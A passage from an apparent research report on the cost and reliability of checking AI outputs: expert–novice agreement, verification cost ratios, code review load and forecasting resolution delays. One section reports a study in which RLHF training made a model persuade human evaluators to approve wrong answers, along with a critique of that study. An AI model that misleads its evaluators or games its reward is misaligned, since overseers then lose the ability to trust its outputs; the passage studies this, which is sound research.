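| Novices are careless on every item | 90.5% | 56.5% | 66.2% | 68% | 81% |
| Experts and novices alike split 70 to 30 on every item | 58% | 58% | 58% | No settled answer | No settled answer |

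Some algebra ties the three figures together. On a given item, let $e$ be the share of experts who choose answer A and $q$ the share of novices who do. As in the ceiling calculation, two members of one group agree with probability $e^2 + (1-e)^2$ or $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An expert and a novice agree with probability $eq + (1-e)(1-q)$. Averaging over items gives

$$\frac{A_{EE} + A_{NN}}{2} - A_{EN} = \text{average of } (e-q)^2.$$

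The left side is the expert–novice gap. It is 0.243 for the misconception, 0.073 for the careless novices and 0 for the evenly disputed task. The gap can't be negative, and it is zero only if both groups split in the same proportions on every item, however much people disagree within each group. Because the formula squares the differences, a large difference on a few items adds more to the gap than a small difference on every item.

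The identity holds for raw agreement between individual raters. It fails for κ, and it fails if researchers average several raters before comparing them, as many do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts gave 1,050 ratings each. Because the experts sometimes disagreed, the researchers did not treat their labels as ground truth. They compared the reliability among the three experts with the reliability between the median expert rating and the ratings of crowd workers or language models. This comparison is sensible, but agreement with a median, like accuracy against a majority vote, is usually higher than agreement with a single expert.

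### Lay ratings of emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among experts, among novices and between the two groups in *What Users Cannot See*. The participants judged a language model's answers to distressed people's posts on Reddit. The model answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two annotators from a university's counselling program coded 60 of the answers. Ninety-four American adults without that training rated the same 60 and 30 more, with about three ratings per answer.

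The raters looked for three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's account of what happened and who was at fault. The figures for two lay raters are intraclass correlations, and the others are a version of κ that penalizes large differences more than small ones. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement, but they are not interchangeable.

| Compared ratings | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
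|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Lay raters barely agreed with one another about endorsement, but their average agreed with the experts' average about as well as one expert agreed with the other. The lay raters seem more like the careless novices in the worked example than the misled ones, since averaging their ratings recovered some signal. The experts' agreement on endorsement was also low, and the estimate was uncertain (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64).

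Chi and colleagues instead stress that a majority of lay raters spotted endorsement in only 18 (60%) of the 30 cases where both experts marked some form of it as present. For soothing the rate was 86%. But lay raters also raised more false alarms about soothing, in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none, against 14% for endorsement. J, which is one minus the sum of the miss and false alarm rates, is 0.45 for soothing, 0.47 for reframing and 0.46 for endorsement. By that measure the lay majority was about equally informative about all three, though its errors on endorsement leaned towards misses. The calculation covers only cases on which the experts agreed, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

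The lay raters' overall opinions were even less informative about endorsement. In a larger set of answers coded by language models, the friend's answers endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's, yet lay raters found the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn very little about endorsement. This is not always a fault because, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, agreeing with a user who has been treated unfairly can be the right response.

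### Where crowds match experts, and where they don't

The gap between expert and novice judgment is small on some tasks. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid six crowd workers to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Either three or all six workers labelled each of the 1,200 comments in the reference set. A specialist then relabelled 120 of these without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where it had split.

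Unanimous items need checking for shared misconceptions because they show no disagreement that would signal an error. In the worked example, an expert would agree with three unanimous novices only about 68% of the time, but here the specialist contradicted a unanimous crowd on just three comments. The specialist also agreed with individual workers more often than the workers agreed with each other, with an average κ of 0.65 against 0.47. The workers' errors therefore seem to have been largely individual, which is why a majority vote helped.

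The result is partly due to preparation. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten workers only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and Fleiss' κ was 0.175. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. They also recruited new workers and dropped one who agreed with hardly anyone on the second question. α was 0.49 in the next round and 0.43 in the main one.

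A language model, Qwen3.5, showed a different pattern. It agreed with the specialist on 75.8% of the comments, and in 26 of the 29 disagreements it flagged hostility where the specialist saw none. It tended to infer references to immigrants that the text didn't contain, and to read support for a restrictive policy as hostility towards people. Because these errors were mostly in one direction, as they would be with a misconception, asking the same model again and taking a vote would not remove them.

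*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that human novices share a misconception. In the study, 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks by whether and how the speaker was evaluating something, with two students on each talk. An experienced linguist labelled a sample of the same sentences. On talks about entertainment, the students' agreement with each other on whether a sentence was evaluative was among the highest of the eleven subject areas, with a κ above 0.5. When the linguist's labels were included, agreement on that subject was among the lowest. This second figure covers all three people, including the students' agreement with each other, so the students' agreement with the linguist may have been lower still.

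The evidence is thin, however. Each subject had two talks, and with only one linguist there is no figure for agreement between experts. A second linguist might have agreed with the students.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make a broader comparison, across 14 political science papers, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. For each paper, they labelled 100 of its texts for one concept, such as negative campaigning, using written instructions. All three were doctoral students in political science, but they had no training in the particular coding schemes and did not discuss hard cases. Thirteen language models and 165 crowd workers used the same instructions, though each crowd worker saw only 20 texts from one paper.

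On the seven papers where the students agreed most with each other, their α averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at an α between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven papers, the students' α fell to 0.28 and the models' α with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the students less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention. The crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts the students disagreed on, which suggests that the texts or the instructions caused some of the disagreement.

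The students were not experts on all 14 topics. For two of the papers, specialists labelled some of the texts, and Nakamura and colleagues found no systematic sign that the students disagreed with the specialists more than with one another. Low expert–novice agreement on such tasks may therefore have little to do with the novices' lack of expertise.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, GPQA, used the gap between experts and novices to choose its questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. One expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the revised version. Then three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it with free access to the web.

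The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly. The non-experts spent more than half an hour on the average question and answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The designers favoured questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong, so the gap reflects how they selected questions as well as how hard science is in general.

GPQA's figures measure accuracy against an expert-written answer key. They show how poorly outsiders would verify answers if they had to work them out themselves. Checking an answer that comes with an explanation may be easier or harder, depending on how good the explanation is and how misleading a bad one can be.

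### Training on novices' approval

The worked example shows why the gap matters for training. A model that always gave the true answer would get a novice's approval 68% of the time. A model that always gave the answer most novices believe would get approval 95% of the time and be right on 70% of items. Training that moved a model from giving true answers to giving popular ones would raise approval by 27 percentage points and lower accuracy by 30.

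Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it against two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

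People assessed the model's answers from before and after training without being told which version they were judging. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
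| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate on story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

The cause, however, may be a flaw in the training setup rather than what the study's title suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but never the story. Neither the model being trained nor its verifier had the information needed to find the correct answer,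 so training could reward little besides persuasiveness.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, supplying the full stories and having a newer language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation. They noted a milder form of the same fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

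Wen and colleagues' human figures still measure how convincing a model can become when its reward does not depend on the evidence. They are poor evidence that ordinary feedback from novices has that effect, because a novice who has read the story has far more information than those reward models had. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and say it has already appeared in production systems optimized for user feedback.

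### Experts who disagree, and experts who share a convention

One objection to using experts as the reference is that they disagree with one another too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They tried to make an 8-billion-parameter language model reproduce each expert's scores. Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. Adding an expert's written criteria to the information used to edit the model lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is partly tacit and that a single stable standard may not exist.

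Their evidence for this is indirect. A small model's failure to copy an expert from a few examples may reflect the limits of the model or the method. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so these may not be the criteria they used. Agreement between experts on the same proposals would be a more direct test, and the gap already takes it into account. If two experts agree only 58% of the time, a novice who agrees with them 58% of the time matches them as well as another expert does.

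A harder objection is that experts may agree because they learned the same convention. Imamovic and colleagues discuss the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years." The theory they used classifies this as an assessment of a thing, the hundred years, although "weird" is more typically used to judge people. One student chose the wrong category, but the mistake was about the theory, and someone who had never heard of the theory could understand the sentence perfectly. The experts in several of these studies also had shared training. Both of Chi and colleagues' annotators came from the same counselling program, and one of the three experts in the study of empathic communication had trained with another.

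In some tasks, the developer wants the model to learn a convention, such as a platform's rule for separating hostility from criticism of policy. If experts and novices disagree because a convention is unwritten, writing it down should close much of the gap. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on one paper, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students (α) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with the students more, although two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions. Clearer rules can also settle doubtful cases arbitrarily. Nakamura and colleagues warn that labelling every unclear text "no" could raise agreement while making the labels a worse measure of the concept.

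When experts claim to know a truth rather than just a rule, a developer can check whether they still disagree after hearing an explanation. In GPQA, some experts who had answered wrongly recognized a clear mistake once they saw the question writer's reasoning, and excluding those cases raised expert accuracy from 65% to 74%. If an expert withdraws an answer after seeing the argument, that is some evidence that the question has a right answer, though people also defer to confident explanations. Continued disagreement from an expert who understands the argument is evidence of a real dispute. Recruiting experts from different institutions also helps, since they are less likely to have learned the same habits.

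### When to hire experts

A large gap between expert and novice judgments is a reason to hire experts if the experts agree with each other, preferably having trained in different places. If the novices also agree with each other, collecting more novice labels would not help, because the majority would repeat the same misconception. The developer can instead add the missing knowledge to the instructions and measure again, which may be cheaper than paying experts to label every item. If the novices disagree with each other, a majority vote of five or more novices may be enough.

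Experts are often needed for only part of a task. The gap can differ between the criteria of one rubric, so it makes sense to compute it separately for each criterion. Another option is to send experts only the items on which novices disagree. In Hakimi and colleagues' sample, this would have caught 11 of the 14 disagreements with the specialist while using the specialist on a third of the comments. It would fail badly in the worked example, where three novices disagree on about 14% of both the misconception items and the ordinary ones, so their disagreement doesn't help identify the misconception. Before relying on this scheme, a developer needs to ask experts to relabel a random sample of the items on which novices agree unanimously.

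If experts disagree with each other, a judgment from one of them is only that person's opinion. The question may be unclear, as it was in the coding scheme that Nakamura and colleagues rewrote, so the developer should revise it and have the experts label a fresh sample. If they still disagree when the question is clear and they have the same information, the task has no settled standard. The developer then has to decide whose judgment the model should follow, or reward only the narrower qualities that experts agree on.

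## The cost of checking an answer relative to producing it

Experts often judge better than novices, but they charge more, and a developer may need verdicts on thousands of answers. The cost ratio is the cost of checking one answer divided by the cost of producing it. When a developer checks $N$ answers to the same problem,

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{F/N + c}{g}.$$

$F$ is the one-time cost of setting up the check for a problem, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. Each check costs $c$, and each answer costs $g$ to produce.

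### Spreading the setup cost

Suppose a test suite for one programming problem costs $100 to write, each run of the tests costs $0.001, and a model produces an answer for $0.02.

| Answers checked | Setup cost per answer | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | 500 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.0001 | 0.055 |

Checking becomes cheaper than producing after about 5,300 answers. The ratio of checking cost to production cost cannot fall below 0.05, which is the cost of running the check once divided by the cost of producing one answer. The ratio therefore depends on the number of answers as well as the task.

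Training often uses a problem only a few times. If a training run makes eight attempts at this problem and never returns to it, the ratio is 625. Ready-made answer keys avoid the setup work because somebody else has already done it. Sudoku avoids most of it because one short program can check every puzzle, which spreads the work of writing the program over all the puzzles and all the answers to them.

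The cost of human judgment per item barely falls with volume. A reader paid $15 an hour who spends ten minutes on a short story costs $2.50. If the story cost $0.02 to generate, checking it costs 125 times as much as producing it, whether there are ten stories or a million.

### Error rates, payers and units

Two cost ratios are comparable only if the checks are equally accurate. In the earlier example of careless novices, one novice was right 68% of the time and a majority of five was right 81% of the time. If each judgment costs $1 and each answer $0.02, the ratio is 50 for one novice and 250 for five. Using an expert who is right 95% of the time and charges $10 gives a ratio of 500.

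The accuracy a developer needs from a verifier also depends on what share of the answers are right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, 99% of those it accepts are right. If only one answer in a thousand is right, just 9% of those it accepts are right, and getting back to 99% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this problem in a theoretical model of AI discovery, where a system generates candidates, keeps those that a verifier accepts and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, so a false-positive rate that was once harmless can let in more errors than discoveries. Adequate checking may therefore become more expensive even if the price of running the same verifier stays the same.

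*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger models make errors that are harder for model-based verifiers to detect. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old verifier may therefore pay the same for each check and get a less accurate verdict.

The ratio also depends on whose time it includes. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that the author of a scientific paper works out the structure of its argument once, while every reviewer and reader who checks the paper has to reconstruct it. If an author spends 100 hours and three reviewers spend four hours each, the ratio is 0.12 for the journal. If a thousand readers then spend an hour each checking the paper, the ratio is above 10 for the field. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a structured record of claims, evidence and assumptions. In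 the formula, this raises $F$ to lower $c$. If a blueprint takes ten hours to write and saves each reader fifteen minutes, 40 readers together save as much time as it took to write. Ma has built a prototype, but how much time blueprints save in practice is an open question.

The ratio of checking to production depends on whether it is measured in money, human hours or waiting time. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) added verifiers to agent workflows, in which calls to language models and tools feed into one another. These verifiers call a model again, for example to criticize an answer or to take a vote over several attempts. A single verifier multiplied the cost of a step by up to 53.2 and its latency, the time a user waits, by up to 28.9. Some of the verifiers also rewrite the answer, so these figures include some production as well as checking.

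Spending more on verification did not reliably make the results more accurate, and some verifiers made them worse. Ro and colleagues therefore looked for the steps where a check would help most. They inserted faults into more than 100 workflows and found that errors in the last step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first, since later steps often corrected mistakes in the middle. Their system checks the riskiest steps within a budget and picks a verifier for each. It cost 26% less than choosing verifiers with a search-based method. It also lets later steps start before a check has finished and redoes them if the verifier changes the answer substantially. This cut running time by up to 48.7%, but some work had to be repeated.

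### Fact-checking machine-written articles

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, measured the cost of producing misinformation and the cost of checking it. They asked seven language models for 5,880 false or misleading news articles, using several methods to get them to comply, and had an AI agent with web search fact-check the usable ones. The table shows the average cost per article in US cents for four of the models and for all seven together.

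| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Fact-checking | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The cost of checking an article varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the seven models that wrote the articles, while the cost of writing one varied by a factor of 33. Grok's ratio of checking cost to writing cost is 47 times Gemini's, mainly because Grok's articles were much cheaper to write and only slightly more expensive to check.

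Huang and colleagues estimated the checking costs by counting the agent's searches at 2.5 cents each and inferring its use of the language model from the length of its transcripts. Search fees made up nearly two-thirds of the total, so a search service at half the price would lower the overall ratio from about 12 to about 8, even if the articles stayed the same. The agent could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data, so the cost per settled article must be higher than the cost per article in the table. The writing costs exclude failed and refused requests, which makes writing look somewhat cheaper than it was.

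The same arithmetic explains why the ratio rises over time for a task that hasn't changed. In the test-suite example, suppose the cost of an answer falls from $0.02 to $0.002. For 10,000 answers, the checks still cost $110, but the answers cost $20 instead of $200, so the ratio rises from 0.55 to 5.5. The total bill falls from $310 to $130, so a developer training on this problem is better off, although the higher ratio gives the opposite impression.

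Cheap answers do become a problem if people respond by producing more of them. If the developer keeps spending $200 on answers, that now buys 100,000 of them. The program checks them all for $200, so the ratio is 1. But if each answer needs a $1 human judgment, the cost of checking rises from $10,000 to $100,000. Ma argues similarly that the scientific community can keep filtering papers only while the effort of checking each one, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within its capacity. Ma thinks better AI may not restore the balance, because careless authors can keep using it to produce plausible papers, while better verification has to be applied to each paper separately.

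A developer comparing tasks should report $F$ and $c$ next to the ratio. The ratio may be high only because answers take little work to produce, or low only because they take a lot.

### Tasks that models check better than they solve

Some tasks are easier to check than to solve, even when the same kind of model does both. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge whether proposed solutions were correct. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering in both roles.

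Verifier accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of how much checking helps. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 82%. A verifier that accepts every answer from a solver that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 90%, but it's useless. Lu and colleagues therefore use verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain is 22 percentage points for the first verifier (54/66 against 60/100) and zero for the second.

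Gain does not account for the work of producing and checking answers. The first verifier accepts 66 of every 100 answers, so getting one accepted answer requires producing and checking about 1.5 answers on average. The gain may still be worth the extra work, particularly if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

Verifier accuracy was higher on benchmarks that models solved well, probably in part because a verifier that tends to accept answers looks accurate when most answers are right. But verifiers also did well relative to solvers, and gains were higher, on Sudoku, 3SAT (a type of logic puzzle) and two sets of maths problems. Gains were lower on benchmarks of common sense, social science and natural science, including GPQA. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. A model that doesn't know which chemical forms in a reaction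 won't recognize the right name, whereas anyone can check that a completed Sudoku has no repeated digits.

Matrix multiplication also fell outside the easily checked group, and Lu and colleagues note that checking it offers no shortcut like Sudoku's. Freivalds' algorithm does provide a more modest one. It multiplies a random list of zeros and ones by the two original matrices in turn, multiplies the same list by the proposed product, and compares the results. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, one round needs at most 30,000 multiplications, against a million to redo the product by the standard method, and it misses a wrong product at most half the time. Ten rounds miss fewer than one in a thousand and still need less than a third of the work. A language model that checks by redoing the calculation saves nothing, so the measured work of checking depends on the method as well as the task.

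Lu and colleagues found that models gained little from checking their own answers, and that models from a different family made better verifiers. The more similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. A second call to the same model may therefore double the cost while adding almost no information.

### Code review at a firm with a productivity target

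In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

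Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose about 1.7 times, since there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but the share with such a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, so each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, while approvals without comment and automated reviews absorbed most of the growth. This agrees with the figures from He and colleagues, in which the typical reviewer gave about three commented reviews a month throughout,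 and roughly twice as many silent approvals.

The effect on quality is unclear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were followed by bug fixes no more often than by new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss defects that take a long time to surface. Many of the skipped reviews might have found nothing important had they been done, or the damage may appear later.

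This case also shows how much the choice of unit matters. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If the ratio counted only tool spending, production would have become much more expensive relative to review. But engineers were producing far more in only slightly more working days, so production took fewer human hours per unit of output.

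One company with generous AI budgets may not be typical, but others have reported similar effects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and their review time rose by 91%. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that more and larger pull requests, along with poorer quality, were leading to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The software company StrongDM has gone further, and its instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

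### The verification budget

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic rule for which tasks count as verifiable. A task is verifiable if the cost of having a person check it, $c_H$, is less than a verification budget $B$, the most that anyone is willing to pay for the check. They set

$$c_H = w(S)\cdot\frac{t}{S},$$

where $t$ is the time until the truth of the answer becomes apparent, $S$ is the checker's experience, and $w(S)$ is the pay that someone with that experience commands.

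Suppose a task has $t$ equal to two hours and a budget of $55. A junior checker with $S=1$ who earns $30 an hour costs $60, which is over budget. A senior checker with $S=4$ who earns $100 an hour costs $50, so the task is verifiable. If demand for senior checkers raises their pay to $150 an hour, the cost rises to $75 and the task is no longer verifiable, even though the task itself is the same.

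The model has a separate formula for the cost of automating a task, and this cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. AI labour is productive in the model only on tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automation to fall faster than the cost of checking. They also expect firms to deploy AI on unchecked tasks anyway, because each firm gains while others bear much of the risk. They measure the danger by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share people can check affordably.

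That gap can understate the share of tasks that AI can do but people can't affordably check. Suppose AI can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 35%, so the gap is 25 points. If 10% of all tasks are checkable but not yet automatable, only 25% are both checkable and automatable, and AI can do another 35% without an affordable check. The gap could be zero while many automated tasks still went unchecked.

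Several of the model's assumptions fit poorly with the measurements above. The formula doesn't include setup cost or the number of answers, so it can't reproduce the fall from 500 to 0.55 in the test-suite example. Catalini and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any check a program can perform as ordinary production rather than human verification. That leaves out the main decision a developer faces, which is whether to write the tests. The formula also treats time spent waiting for the truth as paid work, on the grounds that whoever vouches for an answer bears the risk until then. It has no error rate either, although a developer can usually get a more accurate check by spending more money.

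The model also assumes that the same party faces both the budget and the cost. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates the worker who checks the answer from the institution that relies on the result. In an example using the paper's illustrative values, a worker is right 75% of the time and an AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success, loses 6 from failure and spends effort worth 2.5 when doing the task by hand. The worker therefore gets $8\times0.75 - 6\times0.25 - 2.5 = 2.0$ from doing it by hand and $8\times0.65 - 6\times0.35 = 3.1$ from passing on the AI's answer unchecked. If the worker is poor at spotting errors, checking isn't worth the effort either. The institution gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort, so its value falls from 6.75 to 4.9 when the worker passes on the AI's answer unchecked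 instead of doing the task by hand.

The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. With the same values, but an easier task that the worker loses only 1 by doing, a small improvement in the ability to spot errors can make the worker switch from doing every task by hand to delegating every task and checking with about three-quarters of full effort. Real workers probably change more gradually because they face a mixture of tasks. But checking can stop even when an institution would have paid for it, and a single budget cannot represent this.

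The most serious omission from the rule for a single task is the number of checks needed. Catalini and colleagues treat human time as finite in the economy as a whole, but a task passes their test if its own check is affordable, however many other checks need the same people. Suppose a developer wants doctors to check 10,000 medical answers. Each check takes five minutes at $120 an hour, so it costs $10, which is less than the $15 a verdict is worth. But the checks take 833 hours in total, and five doctors who can each spare two hours a day would need 83 working days. A developer who needs the labels next month has to find more doctors, check only a sample, or accept a less accurate judge.

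## How long the truth takes to arrive, and how often it never does

More doctors would shorten those 83 days, because the only delay is the doctors' time, but they wouldn't shorten the wait to check a forecast about next year. Catalini and colleagues use a single number for the wait in their formula, but some answers to a task may be settled tomorrow, some in ten years and some never.

### The resolution curve

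The resolution delay of an item is the time between an answer and the moment its correctness becomes known. The resolution curve covers all the items in a task:

$$F(t) = \frac{\text{items settled within time } t \text{ of the answer}}{\text{all items}}.$$

The share of items settled so far starts at zero, rises over time and levels off at the resolved fraction, the share that anyone ever settles.

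Suppose a developer collects 100 forecasts of football results and 100 verdicts on whether rumours of company mergers are true. Of the matches, 96 go ahead, half of them within a week and the rest within a fortnight. Only 20 of the rumours are ever confirmed or denied, with the same timing. The median delay among settled items is one week for both tasks, even though the football task supplies almost five times as many labels. The difference shows in $F$, which at one week is 0.48 for the matches and 0.10 for the rumours, and which levels off at 0.96 and 0.20.

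The plateau alone is also misleading. We will almost certainly learn how accurate a forecast of Japan's population in 2050 was, but not in time to help train a model this year.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, describe three live tests of forecasting models whose planned delays differ widely. Polymarket-Sim, which they built, covers events due the next day and gives scores within two to three days. FutureX covers events in the coming week, and its organizers release results about two weeks after the forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions settle in a week and others take ten years.

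### Estimating the curve while items are still open

Developers usually want the curve before every item has had time to settle. If they drop the open items, the resolved fraction comes out as 100%. If they count them as failures, a question from yesterday weighs as much as one that has been open for a year. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival while many patients are still alive, uses each item only for as long as somebody has observed it:

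$$\hat F(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of items that settle at delay $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still open and under observation just before $t_i$. Suppose a developer has asked 100 questions on various dates and looks at them today.

| Weeks since the question | Open and observed | Settle | Share of those open | Estimated $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
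| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.70 |

Twenty questions drop out of the table after the first row because the developer asked them only two weeks ago, and ten more drop out after the second because they are four weeks old. Another 15 are still open after six weeks. A simple count gives 55 settled questions out of 100, but the estimator gives 70% within five weeks because it allows for the recent questions that will probably settle later.

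This estimate works only if recent questions settle at the same rate as older ones. If the developer has lately switched to harder questions with longer horizons, the estimate is too high. The estimate also doesn't extend past the age of the oldest question. The curve above reaches 0.70 at five weeks, and the remaining 30% might settle in week ten or never.

Cancelled items that can no longer settle have to stay in the denominator. Suppose 50 of 100 matches are called off in the first week and the other 50 are played in the second. If the developer treats the cancelled matches as merely unobserved from then on, the estimator has only 50 open items in week two. All of them settle, so it returns a plateau of 100%, although the true resolved fraction is 50%.

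### When the first answers are all "yes"

Items that settle early are often a biased sample. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen by 31 December, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. A "yes" settles on the day of the event, but a "no" can't settle until the year ends. By midyear 15 questions have settled, all as "yes".

A common reward for forecasts is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A model trained on the 15 settled questions gets the best reward by always forecasting 100%. Over all 100 questions, that forecast has an average Brier score of 0.70. Always forecasting 30% would get a better score of 0.21.

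More generally, let $b$ be the true share of "yes" answers, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the shares of the "yes" and "no" questions that have settled when training starts. The settled questions then teach a base rate of

$$\frac{b\,r_1}{b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_0}.$$

At midyear $r_1$ is 0.5 and $r_0$ is 0, which gives 100%. If $r_1$ were 0.9 and $r_0$ were 0.6, the result would be 39% instead of 30%. The estimated base rate is right only if $r_1$ and $r_0$ are equal. Statisticians often correct such samples by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of item. That would work in the second case if the developer knew $r_1$ and $r_0$, but the midyear sample has no "no" answers to reweight.

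The developer can instead ask a question whose answers are already known, such as "Will it happen by 30 June?" At midyear, 15 of the answers are "yes" and 85 are "no", and all 100 are usable. If an event hasn't happened in the first half of the year, that is also evidence about the second half, since only 15 of the 85 questions still open, or 18%, will end in "yes".

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the same problem in published tests of forecasting models. Their example of the opposite bias is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. By 2025 people knew the answer was "no", but nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026. A model that knows the question has settled by 2025 can therefore work out the answer without forecasting. At least 3.8% of questions had settled early in this way in one dataset,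 which covered questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 10% had in another. They recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed the answer, whichever it was.

### Training on the past

One way to avoid the wait is to train a model on past events and hide everything published after the forecast date. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B in *Future-as-Label*.

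1. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about events expected after it, using only the earlier articles.
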